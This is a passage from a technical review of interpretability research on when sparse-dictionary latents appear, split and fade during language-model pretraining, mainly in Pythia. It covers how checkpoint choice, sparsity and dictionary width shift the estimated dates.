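Here $g_i^t$ is how strongly the output measure responds to a small step in the latent's direction at checkpoint $t$. If training changed this sensitivity by the same factor for every latent, the norms would rank the latents perfectly. Correlations of around 0.8 imply that the factor differs between latents, so adding the same delay to every norm date won't give the effect dates.

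The norm does worst between Pythia's steps 64 and 512 and across the two longest gaps, from step 2,000 to the end of Pythia's training and from 33 to 3,048 billion tokens in OLMo. Over a long gap, the later layers have more time to change how they use each latent. At step 64, Pythia's accuracy on agreement is near chance, so the later layers are only beginning to use the information.

### The decoder norm and the firing rate

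He and colleagues classified the 24,576 latents in their main Pythia-1B dictionary by norm, then recounted early decay using two rules based on firing rates. A latent's firing rate here is the share of readout rows on which it is active, not the share of tokens in running text.

| Rule for early decay | Share of latents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Norm: the early-decaying profile, with an early maximum well above the late one | 24.1% | 5,900 |
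| Firing rate: peaks by step 1,000 and ends below half its peak | 6.5% | 1,600 |
| Firing rate: average up to step 1,000 exceeds the average from step 14,000 by more than 0.2 of the peak | 41.0% | 10,100 |

The two firing-rate rules differ by 34.5 percentage points, about twice as much as either differs from the norm rule. In this dictionary, then, the wording of a rule matters at least as much as whether it uses the norm or the firing rate. The rules also cover different periods and compare different values (maxima, end points or averages), so the table does not isolate the effect of switching between norm and firing rate.

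The different shapes of norm and firing-rate curves probably contribute to the disagreement. For example, a hypothetical latent's norm might drop to 40% of its peak after step 1,000 while its firing rate drops to 70%. This latent decays early under the norm rule, and also under the looser firing-rate rule because the averages differ by 0.3. It does not decay early under the stricter firing-rate rule, because it keeps more than half its peak rate.

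The totals imply that at least 17.6% of the dictionary, or some 4,300 latents, changes category between the two rules. This minimum assumes that every latent that decays early by the stricter firing-rate rule also decays early by norm. Under both rules, early decay almost vanishes when the dictionary leaves out the checkpoints before step 256.

Different measures agree better on when the dictionary as a whole changes most. He et al. combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in norms, changes in firing rates and rotation of decoder vectors, by taking their geometric mean, which is high only where several measures are high together. This score peaks between steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models. To test whether the overlap could be chance, they shifted each measure in time separately and recomputed the score. The real peak stood out clearly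 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B ($p = 0.005$ for each) and less clearly in Pythia-6.9B ($p = 0.04$).

The six measures are not independent, because they all come from one dictionary and the gate ties firing rates to norms. Two measurements on the readout give somewhat earlier dates. The main directions of the Pythia-160M readout move most between steps 128 and 256, and 19 of the 35 word categories tested in that model become decodable at step 256. The measurements all place the readout's reorganisation in roughly the first 1% of training, but the dates within that period differ severalfold.

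### Two Pythia timelines in training steps

At 2 million tokens per step, the Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues used fall at about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, so the effects they measured can be placed on the same timeline as the norms of Ge and colleagues.

| Steps | Decoder norms in Pythia-160M | Effects on agreement in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 512 | Latents present from the start dip near step 128 and recover | Latents for word endings such as "-ists" and "-ans" gain most of their effect |
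| 512 to 2,000 | Most emergent latents begin to grow, around step 1,000 | Accuracy passes 90%, and some latents for regular plural nouns gain most of their effect |
| 2,000 to 143,000 | Emergent latents peak at many different steps | Latents for prepositions, first names and line breaks gain most of their effect |

The timelines are compatible, but the effect study has too few checkpoints to show whether norms or effects come first. Its last interval covers almost 99% of training, so an effect that appeared at step 3,000 looks the same as one that appeared at step 100,000.

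The first row is more suggestive. Latents for word endings affect agreement by step 512, before most emergent latents have begun to grow. They resemble the token-specific latents that Ge and colleagues found at step 0. If they are the same kind of latent, a norm rule would date them to step 0 and an effect rule to between steps 64 and 512. This inference combines results from two models and two dictionaries. Bayazit and colleagues' public crosscoders contain both norms and effects for these latents, so anyone could check the inference directly.

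*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) adds a case in which a behaviour appears before most of the latents associated with it. It tracks the copying of repeated random sequences across five series of checkpoints from Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. It also uses two internal scores, one that rises when an attention head attends to the previous token and another that rises when a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, as induction requires.

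At step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the previous-token score has reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, but the model's advantage on repeated text is only 0.022 nats and the induction score is 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at about step 1,000, the advantage is 9.7 nats and the induction score is 0.93. The previous-token score therefore rises before the behaviour appears, while the induction score and the behaviour jump in the same interval.

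By contrast, Ge and colleagues found that the norms of most induction latents in Pythia-6.9B rise between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If the larger model learns to copy at about the same time as the smaller ones, it does so at least ten times earlier in training than most of these norms rise. Both findings could hold, because general copying may need only a few early components, while many of the later latents may handle particular kinds of repeated text or take over from earlier latents. But the time when the norms of latents labelled "induction" rise would then be a poor estimate of when the model learned to copy.

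### How close any study comes to using all four

No published study appears to date the same latents by all four tests. Most comparisons pair the norm with one other measurement. Bayazit and colleagues pair it with the indirect effect, and He and colleagues pair it with the firing rate. Minder and colleagues pair it with scaling ratios, but they compare a base model with its chat version rather than pretraining checkpoints. Ge and colleagues have norms and effects for the same latents at 32 checkpoints, but they do not compare the birth dates based on norms with those based on effects.

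Stecher and colleagues follow firing patterns, directions and effects through pretraining, but they can't use a norm test because their dictionaries fix every decoder vector at length 1. They identify roughly 50 long-lived latents each in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. By their firing-based rule, 73% of these latents in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one already exist at step 1,000. The smaller model's loss is still above 5 nats at that step, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

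The directions of these latents settle much later. At step 1,000 their firing patterns already correlate strongly with the final ones, but their decoder vectors are almost unrelated to the final vectors. In Pythia-160M, putting the step-1,000 decoder vectors into the final dictionaries raised the loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 nats from removing the latents. In Pythia-410M, the replacement raised the loss by 0.61 nats and removal raised it by 0.52.

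A rule that identifies features by their firing would therefore date most of these latents to step 1,000 or earlier, while a rule that requires a direction close to the final one would date them much later. The early directions may still have been useful at step 1,000, despite the result of the swap. The rest of the network also changed after that step, and its later layers may have learned to use the same information along a new direction.

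In Pythia-160M, the damage from removing all the long-lived latents together also grows from checkpoint to checkpoint, apart from a dip at step 120,000. This fits the usual order, in which a feature is recognisable before it has its full influence on the outputs. But the measurement covers the whole group, across several layers, so it doesn't give a causal birth date for any single latent. Removing latents one at a time did not distinguish broad latents, such as these, from narrow ones.

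A study could run all four tests with an existing kind of dictionary, the crosscoder. Once a researcher has fitted one to enough checkpoints, its norms are available immediately. Running the same text through each checkpoint gives firing rates and scaling ratios, and gradients on a set of test prompts give estimated effects. Choosing cut-offs that make the dates comparable is harder, because two reasonable sets of cut-offs can put the same tests in opposite orders, as the invented latent shows.

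## How far do dates move with the checkpoints and dictionary settings?

A researcher who fixes the test and the cut-off can still get different dates by choosing other checkpoints or fitting the dictionary differently. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of Pythia. He and colleagues varied the settings of dictionaries fitted to the readout's weights, while Ge and colleagues ran fewer checks on crosscoders fitted to activations. Results from one kind of dictionary may not hold for the other.

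### A birth date is an interval

Both studies use 32 checkpoints, including all 20 public ones before step 10,000. The checkpoint after step 9,000 is step 14,000, so a latent dated to step 14,000 could have first passed the test at any step in between. The checkpoints give only a latest possible birth date for a latent that passes at the first one, and only an earliest possible date for a latent that never passes.

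| Reported birth date | Previous checkpoint | Width of the interval | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 512 | 488 steps | 0.3% |
| Step 14,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 steps | 3.5% |
| Step 47,000 | 34,000 | 13,000 steps | 9.1% |

Two latents with the same reported date can't be put in order. If one is dated to step 14,000 and the other to step 21,000, the true gap could be almost nothing or almost 12,000 steps. A feature that forms after step 47,000 and vanishes before step 61,000 doesn't show up in any checkpoint.

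Some intervals are easy to narrow with Pythia's public checkpoints, which come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. For example, a researcher can keep a latent's codes, find the direction that best fits them at each checkpoint from step 10,000 to step 13,000, and see where the feature first passes. The interval between steps 512 and 1,000, when many latents begin to grow, can't be narrowed this way because no public checkpoint lies inside it.

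He and colleagues tried to cover unseen checkpoints with less compute. They averaged the encoders and decoders of the two nearest fitted checkpoints, weighted by distance in logarithmic time, and used the result to reconstruct eight unseen checkpoints from step 10,000 onwards. In a Pythia-160M dictionary, the explained variance stayed within 0.011 of its value on checkpoints the dictionary was fitted to. Most of the readout therefore seems to change smoothly late in training. But averaging can't locate a jump, because it makes each latent change gradually between fitted checkpoints, and the test didn't include any checkpoints before step 10,000.

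Coarse checkpoint grids are less of a problem for ordering widely separated events. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* tracks a measure of how many dimensions a network's representations use, which falls to a minimum and then recovers. Coarser sampling can shift the estimated minimum by a few hundred steps, but at every sampling density the minimum came before the network learned each of three hard tasks. The densities, from 76 to 206 checkpoints, come from networks of different sizes, so this is weaker evidence than thinning one network's checkpoints would give.

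Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, date when models learn tasks rather than individual features. They test nine models on 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", at about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart. The models reach a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. In Pythia, however, 20 billion tokens is almost 10,000 steps. Checkpoints that far apart would put every latent that forms around step 1,000 into the first interval, along with most of the features that the two Pythia studies set out to distinguish.

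Liu and colleagues found the consistent order only when they used fixed accuracy thresholds, not when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best accuracy. This isn't evidence against relative cut-offs for decoder norms, because a norm of 0.3, unlike an accuracy of 80%, doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

How researchers choose checkpoints also affects the dates. He and colleagues chose theirs before fitting any dictionary, while Bayazit and colleagues chose theirs where accuracy or activations shifted. The second approach is sensible for studying agreement with only three or four checkpoints, but a feature unrelated to agreement may form in the middle of a long gap between them. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their selection can influence their conclusions.

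### Requiring several checkpoints in a row

Liu and colleagues' rule doesn't require a feature to persist, so a single noisy checkpoint can set the date. Suppose noise pushes an absent feature over the cut-off 5% of the time, independently at each checkpoint. Over 32 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false pass is 81%. Requiring three passes in a row would reduce the chance of a false date to about 0.4%.

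He and colleagues require three passes in a row for their word categories, and report the first of the three as the date. Under this rule, noise can also delay the date of a real feature. If a feature that is present passes each test 90% of the time, it passes the first three only 73% of the time, so its date is too late in about a quarter of cases.

Persistence gives much less protection against errors that repeat. He and colleagues train and test each classifier on the same tokens at every checkpoint, so a split that happens to favor the classifier does so at every checkpoint. For example, one of their 35 categories, nouns for relations, has only 24 tokens. These come from 14 words, because variants such as "dog" and "Dog" would count as separate tokens. With variants of the same word in both the training and test sets, the category passed the three-checkpoint rule by step 1,000. When the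 researchers kept all variants of a word in the same set, its accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance, at every checkpoint. The other 34 categories still passed by step 1,000.

On an uneven grid, three checkpoints can span 48 steps if the first is at step 16, or 28,000 steps if the first is at step 47,000. A feature present from step 16 to step 64 would therefore get a birth date, while one present from step 40,000 to step 70,000, a fifth of all training, would not, because it would pass at only two checkpoints. A feature that forms after step 116,000 can't get a date either, because only two checkpoints remain. Stating the three-checkpoint requirement in training steps, or as a ratio of steps, would treat features more evenly, but the grid would still have to be fine enough to test it.

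### Thinning the grid and cutting it short

Ge and colleagues checked their grid by dropping every other checkpoint and fitting a new crosscoder to the remaining 16. The norm curves showed nearly identical trends. Because the comparison is between plots of many latents, it supports the general pattern, in which some latents are present from the start and others rise around step 1,000, but not the date of any particular latent. Dropping checkpoints also widens the interval around the turning point, which then runs from step 256 to step 1,000 or from step 512 to step 2,000, depending on which half of the checkpoints remains.

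Dropping the earliest checkpoints has a far larger effect than thinning, which keeps the start and end of training more or less in place. In He and colleagues' main readout dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1% of latents are early-decaying, meaning they are strong early and much weaker later. When the researchers fitted another dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same network, starting at step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

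The second dictionary covers the period when the decay happens, so its later start does not explain why it misses the decay. In the original dictionary, latents that peak by step 128 keep nearly all their strength through step 256, then fall to an average of 63% of their peak by step 3,000. When the researchers discarded everything before step 256 from that dictionary's norm curves, 25.4% of latents still counted as early-decaying. The second dictionary, fitted without the earliest checkpoints, describes the same weights with different latents, 91% of which peak at step 256 and never fall below half of that peak.

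Only 23 of the original checkpoints are at step 256 or later, so the new schedule must include at least nine others. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the start of training, because the refit also gives later training more weight. Still, the choice of checkpoints determines whether a quarter of the dictionary seems to fade early or almost none of it does.

The choice of checkpoints also affects comparisons between models. Few latents in OLMo-2-7B decay early, but its first checkpoint in the study is at step 150. He and colleagues conclude that the lack of earlier checkpoints could explain this, even if there is no real difference in how the readout develops. The missing checkpoints can't explain every difference between the models, because most OLMo latents peak late, while most latents in the Pythia refit peak at the first checkpoint.

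### Width and sparsity

He and colleagues also fitted 21 dictionaries to the readouts of three Pythia models, using the same 32 checkpoints. The table shows the fits for Pythia-160M with 8,192 latents, with profiles defined by their norm-curve rules. The sparsity weight sets how heavily the loss penalizes active latents.

| Sparsity weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging | Born by step 32, at least |
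|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 0.5–0.9% | 53% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 43.2% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 43.4% | 28.3% | 71% |
| 1.2 | 22.3% | 57.5% | 19.7% | 80% |
| 1.35 | 18% | 66–67% | 14–15% | 84% |
| 1.8 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 10.0% | 89% |

The last column uses the profiles to give the minimum share of latents born by step 32, if birth means reaching 30% of maximum norm. Under the rules, every persistent or early-decaying latent reaches at least 45% of its maximum by that step, so all of them count. Some late-emerging latents may also pass the cut-off by then, so the true shares could differ less than the figures suggest.

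The fits with weights of 0.4 and above also use an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, while the fits at 0.3 do not. This difference probably has little effect, because the results at 0.4 are close to those at 0.3, and the rise from 1.2% to 82.7% persistent occurs entirely among fits that use the auxiliary loss.

It is harder to say which row is right, because nothing in the fit identifies a correct level of sparsity. As the weight rises from 0.4 to 1.8, the average number of latents active on a readout row at one checkpoint falls from about 160 to about 23, and the share of variance explained falls from 0.75 to 0.53. The sparsest dictionary leaves out almost half the variation, and it may omit some kinds of features more than others. But a dictionary with 160 active latents per readout row may divide features more finely than the network does.

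Dictionary width has a similar effect in Pythia-1B. With the sparsity weight fixed at 0.3, the share of persistent latents rises from 21.7% with 8,192 latents to 44.8% with 16,384 and 64.4% with 24,576. The shape of the penalty may matter as much. One Pythia-160M dictionary with 16,384 latents uses a penalty that levels off four times sooner, and 80.9% of its latents are persistent. With the usual penalty, the share is below 1% in a narrower dictionary and 6.9% in a wider one, so width is unlikely to be the cause. The sparsity weight makes little difference in Pythia-6.9B, where 98% of latents are persistent at both weights tested.

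The median latent's peak falls anywhere from step 0 to step 8,000, depending on the settings. Peaks in the main Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B dictionaries form two clusters, one between steps 16 and 128 and the other late in training. When each cluster holds about half the latents, the median can jump from one cluster to the other even if few individual peaks move. Reporting the two clusters separately would avoid this problem.

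Ge and colleagues fitted activation crosscoders of several widths and took their lifetime figures from the widest. They used a single sparsity weight, 0.3, so we don't know how those lifetimes would change in a sparser crosscoder. The dates also depend on the layer. They found similar norm curves in most middle layers of Pythia-160M, but in the first two layers most latents exist from initialization, so a typical birth date there would be step 0.

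### What agreement between seeds establishes

Refitting with another random seed changes He and colleagues' profile shares by at most about one percentage point and their median peak by at most one checkpoint. Changing the sparsity has a far larger effect, so a study that reports error bars from seeds alone will greatly understate how uncertain its dates are.

Two dictionaries could each have 46% early-decaying latents and still have few latents in common. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn largely different dictionaries. They also found that dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more consistent between seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. If this holds for crosscoders, moving away from L1 to avoid false zeros may make it harder to find the same latent again in a second fit.

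One remedy is to fit dictionaries with several seeds and report individual dates only for latents that recur. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found a fairly clear distinction: many latents reappear in nearly every fit, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fall in between. Together, the latents that don't recur span a region of activation space that is much the same from seed to seed, so they aren't pure noise, but each dictionary divides the region up differently. A researcher could date such a region as a whole, by measuring how much of each checkpoint's activations it accounts for, without dating its individual latents.

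### The reorganisation window

A date for the dictionary as a whole is much more stable. In 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted, the readout changes most between steps 512 and 1,600. In the other, a Pythia-1B dictionary with 16,384 latents, it changes most between steps 1,000 and 3,200, which overlaps with that period. By contrast, the share of latents that are persistent ranges from 1% to 83% across the same dictionaries.

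The question is also easier because each candidate window runs from a checkpoint to roughly 3.2 times that checkpoint's step, so the answer doesn't have to be precise. All 21 fits use the same checkpoints, so their agreement doesn't test whether the result depends on the choice of checkpoints. The upper edge at step 1,600 isn't a measurement, since the study has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The calculation spreads the change between those two checkpoints evenly over logarithmic time and assigns about 70% of it to the window.

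The researchers also checked each main dictionary by resampling its latents 400 times.

| Model | Window | Resamples choosing it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512–1,600 | 370 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-1B | 512–1,600 | 283 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,600 | 222 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 399 | 0.12 |

The last column gives the result of the time-shift test, which used 200 shifted versions per model, so the lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. OLMo-2-7B's window is the most reproducible under resampling, so it doesn't depend on a few latents. But the evidence that this window is meaningful is the weakest of any model's, because chance could easily make its six measures coincide as closely as they do. For Pythia-6.9B, 134 resamples give a window of steps 9,000 to 28,000 instead, so its early window is less secure than the agreement between models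 suggests.

### Rescaling the activations

Both studies rescale each checkpoint's activations before fitting, which makes norms relative and can also move dates. Suppose each activation in a 768-dimensional model is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a token part of length 1 and a position part of length 3. Rescaling the total to $\sqrt{768}$, or 27.7, gives the token part a length of 8.8. If the position part later shrinks to 1, the token part's rescaled length becomes 19.6. With a cut-off at half the maximum, or 9.8, the token feature would seem to appear during training, although the network represents the token exactly as before.

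Ge and colleagues give this explanation for the late peaks of initialization latents in GPT-2. The norms of these latents were already above the threshold at the start, so their birth dates didn't move. A stricter threshold could have moved the birth dates too. Changing the model's seed or the text, by contrast, barely affected the norm curves.

For the readout, He and colleagues subtract the average row and divide by the typical size of the resulting entries. A latent whose contribution stays constant while the rest of the readout grows will therefore seem to fade. Multiplying its norms by the scale saved for each checkpoint recovers its original size, so it is easy to compute dates with and without this rescaling and check whether they agree.

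Even after this correction, some of the movement in a readout latent's norm could come from how the network divides scale between the readout and the layer just before it, with no effect on what the network predicts. That earlier layer multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned gain. If training doubles one coordinate's gain and halves the matching column of the readout, every score stays the same, but the readout's rows change, and so can the decoder norms fitted to them. Rescaling by a single factor per checkpoint can't undo a change in one coordinate.

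## Has a feature split, or has the dictionary divided it?

Dictionary settings also affect how many latents stand for one concept, and so how many births and deaths a study counts. Suppose a latent for plural nouns disappears at step 20,000, and latents for plural people and plural animals appear in its place. The network may have replaced one broad feature with two narrow ones, or it may represent plurals exactly as before while the dictionary divides them differently at different checkpoints. Conversely, a single latent can continue to cover a feature whose direction has turned so far that it might count as two features.

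### One concept, several latents

Ge and colleagues found a clear case of the dictionary dividing a feature in their widest crosscoder for Pythia-160M. Latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages that repeat earlier text. Each appears abruptly, remains for one unbroken stretch of training, then disappears abruptly, and no two are present at the same time. This is temporal splitting, in which a dictionary represents one concept with different latents in different stretches of training.

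The researchers then searched crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 latents for similar decoder vectors, using a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions have cosines of around 0.04 in size, so matches this close are not accidents. At every width, almost exactly one matching latent was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total number of these latents over all of training grew with width. The network is the same in every fit, so the number of times it learned the concept can't depend on the dictionary's width.

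The decoder norms below are invented, but follow the same pattern.

| Step | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 61,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 102,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 143,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, counting each latent separately gives births at steps 2,000, 21,000 and 102,000, and deaths after steps 8,000 and 61,000. Counting them as a group gives one birth, at step 2,000, and no deaths. Each latent lasts two checkpoints, while the group lasts six.

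Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should seldom split a concept, because splitting wastes space in the dictionary. But that is the only disadvantage, since splitting doesn't increase the sparsity penalty. One latent that represents a concept at 24 checkpoints adds 24 contributions to the penalty per token, and three latents that cover eight checkpoints each add the same total. A wide dictionary has more space to spare, and splitting improves the reconstruction if the tokens that express the concept change during training, because each latent can then have a code suited to its own period.

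Adding a second latent improves reconstruction most when the original latent fires often. Suppose the change affects 10% of the tokens on which a latent fires. If the latent fires on 5% of all tokens, a second latent could improve the reconstruction of one token in 200. If it fires on 0.01%, a second latent could improve only one in 100,000. This fits the finding that temporal splitting is rare and occurs mainly among densely firing latents.

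A temporal split can reflect a real change in the network. Ge and colleagues suggest that features' activation patterns become more refined during training. But this refinement may be gradual, and the crosscoder divides it into abrupt switches from one feature to the next. The number of switches depends on the crosscoder's width.

### A feature whose direction turns

Most latents' directions turn sharply around step 1,000, but crosscoders keep one latent for the directions before and after the turn, which is the reverse of dividing one feature among several latents. Ge and colleagues found that the final directions still clearly resemble those just after the turn. Xu and colleagues found that decoder vectors in Pythia-410M approach their final directions in phases.

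Whether this is one feature or two depends on what makes two latents the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures of similarity between latents $j$ and $k$:

$$s_{\text{dir}} = \cos(d_j, d_k), \qquad s_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}, \qquad s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

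Here $e_j$ lists how removing latent $j$ changes each of the model's output scores. The first two measures can provably disagree completely. Two latents can share a direction but never fire on the same token, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions.

If we identify features by direction, a feature whose direction turns at step 1,000 counts as two. If we identify them by the tokens that activate them, the long-lived latents of Stecher and colleagues are single features that turned, because their firing patterns settle well before their directions. About a third of these latents already fire weakly at step 0, so this criterion can place a feature's birth before the network has learned anything. Separate dictionaries can show whether the activating tokens stayed the same, but a crosscoder can't, because its shared code assumes they did.

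Identity by effect depends on the later layers as well. If those layers act as a fixed matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$s_{\text{eff}} = s_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos(J d_j,\; J d_k)$$

The formula compares dictionaries for one model, but it extends to two checkpoints $a$ and $b$ with matrices $J^a$ and $J^b$. Suppose training rotates the activations by $Q$ and the later layers change to compensate, so that $d^b = Q d^a$ and $J^b = J^a Q^{\top}$. Then $J^b d^b = J^a d^a$, so the effect is the same even if $d^a$ and $d^b$ are perpendicular.

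No one has shown that this explains the turn at step 1,000. At step 512, Pythia's outputs still mostly reflect how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, which means many features probably had different effects then. The relative indirect effect used by Bayazit and colleagues can't show whether they did, because it compares only the size of an effect on one task. Two latents may favour "are" over "is" equally but change the other outputs differently.

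To test for a shared rotation, a researcher could fit a rotation that maps half of the latents' decoder vectors at one checkpoint onto the same latents' vectors at another, then apply it to the other half. The features rotated together if the held-out vectors also line up, and moved relative to one another if they don't.

### When a narrow latent takes a broad latent's tokens

A broad latent can also stop firing on some of its tokens because a narrower one fires there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They fitted a four-latent dictionary to artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then let feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, as "elephant" implies "animal". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present,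 and the decoder vector of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features. The reconstruction stayed perfect, with one active latent instead of two representing the pair.

They found the same thing in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, but not to "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder vector points only about a fifth as strongly along the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but its code is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent.

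The table applies this to an invented plural feature. Plural nouns make up 1% of tokens, and plural nouns for people make up 0.4%. The two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Only the general plural direction affects the verb, by 2 on every prompt. Of the prompts, 40% are about people.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, plural latent | 1% | 0.6% |
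| Decoder norm, plural latent | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect, plural latent | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Firing rate, people latent | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Decoder norm, people latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average effect, people latent | 0 | 0.8 |

If the two columns came from dictionaries fitted to neighbouring checkpoints, the plural feature would appear to lose 40% of its firing rate and effect, even though the network had not changed. The two latents' effects still add up to 2.0.

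In a crosscoder, absorption can also make the narrow feature's birth date too early. Suppose the network represents plurals from step 1,000 but separates people from other nouns only from step 10,000. If the plural latent does not activate on nouns for people, the people latent must supply their plural direction from step 1,000. Its norm is then 1 at step 1,000 and 1.41 at step 10,000. A cut-off at 30% of the maximum dates it to step 1,000, before the network makes the distinction. The loss favors absorption in crosscoders, as in other sparse dictionaries, but this example is a deduction from the loss, not a measurement.

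Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own. In the paper's tests on artificial data, broad latents kept firing when narrow ones fired.

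Sparsity can also determine whether a dictionary has narrow latents at all. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider narrow features that share a direction of length 1 and each add a direction of their own, of length $\alpha$. When $k$ of them are active on a token, separate latents reconstruct the activations exactly at a penalty of $k\lambda$. One shared latent has a penalty of only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper if

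$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In artificial data, comparing the costs directly gave a switching point within 15% of this threshold in all 30 settings. Trained dictionaries switched close to the threshold in 12 of 16 cases.

The formula implies that gradual learning can look like a sudden split. Suppose two features are active together, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 at step 1,000, 0.4 at step 4,000 and 0.8 at step 16,000. The threshold is then 0.08, 0.32 and 1.28. In dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint, two narrow latents replace the shared one at step 4,000 if $\lambda$ is 0.2, and at step 16,000 if it is 0.5. This applies only when several narrow features occur on the same token, because with $k = 1$ a separate latent never gives a higher loss than the shared one.

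### Would another fit divide the concept in the same way?

If the network's feature has split, the split should reappear when the dictionary is fitted again. Several studies have measured how many latents reappear in a new fit. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched latents between dictionaries fitted from different random seeds, at three widths. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) did the same for transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the amount of data and compared each dictionary with one fitted to 500 million tokens.

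| Study | What differs between fits | Dictionary | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | 42% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Seed | Gemini, 512 latents | 91.8% |
| | Seed | Gemini, 4,096 latents | 87.0% |
| | Seed | Gemini, 32,768 latents | 54.5% |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Seed | Gemma 3 4B, about 1 million latents | About 2% |
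| Ghosh and colleagues | 5 million or 500 million tokens | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% |
| | 50 million or 500 million tokens | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 28.9% |

The studies use different matching rules, so rows are comparable only within a study. Wider dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their latents. This is a reason for caution about temporal splitting, because Ge and colleagues found more of it in wide crosscoders. The widest Gemini dictionary also allows twice as many active latents, which may partly explain its lower figure.

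Good reconstruction doesn't imply reproducible latents. Ghosh and colleagues' fits on fewer tokens reconstruct the activations nearly as well as their 500-million-token fit. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of latents match under a looser rule, which requires only that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors pick out the same counterpart. But two of the three example pairs they print have the same index in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely unless the fits began from the same random weights, so fits with different seeds would probably agree less.

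These results are some reason for caution about the births and deaths that Stecher and colleagues count. They fitted each dictionary for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 64, which is only 256,000 activations if each batch item is a single token. The 2.2% figure does not apply directly to their work, because they match latents by firing pattern rather than direction and ran controls with other initial weights and a larger budget. Still, fitting two dictionaries to the same checkpoint would show how many births and deaths their matching rule records when the network hasn't changed.

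More training doesn't fully solve the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of latents still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens. In artificial data, they gave 80 features generic directions and confined another 20 to a shared two-dimensional plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every fit, but the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of fits. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so each fit can divide it differently. A birth date for one latent in such a plane would partly reflect how that fit happened to divide it.

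When the researchers fitted dictionaries to a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred between seeds, although many had convincing explanations. Dating only latents that recur across fits, as suggested earlier, would therefore also help exclude latents that do not reflect learning.

### Three tests, and dates for groups

Comparing the tokens that activate each latent is the test that requires the least compute. Latents from a temporal split activate on nearly the same tokens, while narrower successors each activate on a subset of the old latent's tokens. In a crosscoder, the comparison should use each latent's codes at the checkpoint where it is strongest, because the gate may set them to zero at other checkpoints.

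Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a latent splits cleanly, a successor that takes over a share $q$ of its squared activation has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{q}$ to it. Two equal successors each score 0.71, and five each score 0.45. A rule that accepts only single matches of at least 0.5 would therefore record the five-way split as one death and five births. In both cases the squared similarities add up to 1, so the successors together cover everything the old latent did. Suvorikova and colleagues' method handles such splits by dividing each latent's activation among several counterparts instead of choosing one.

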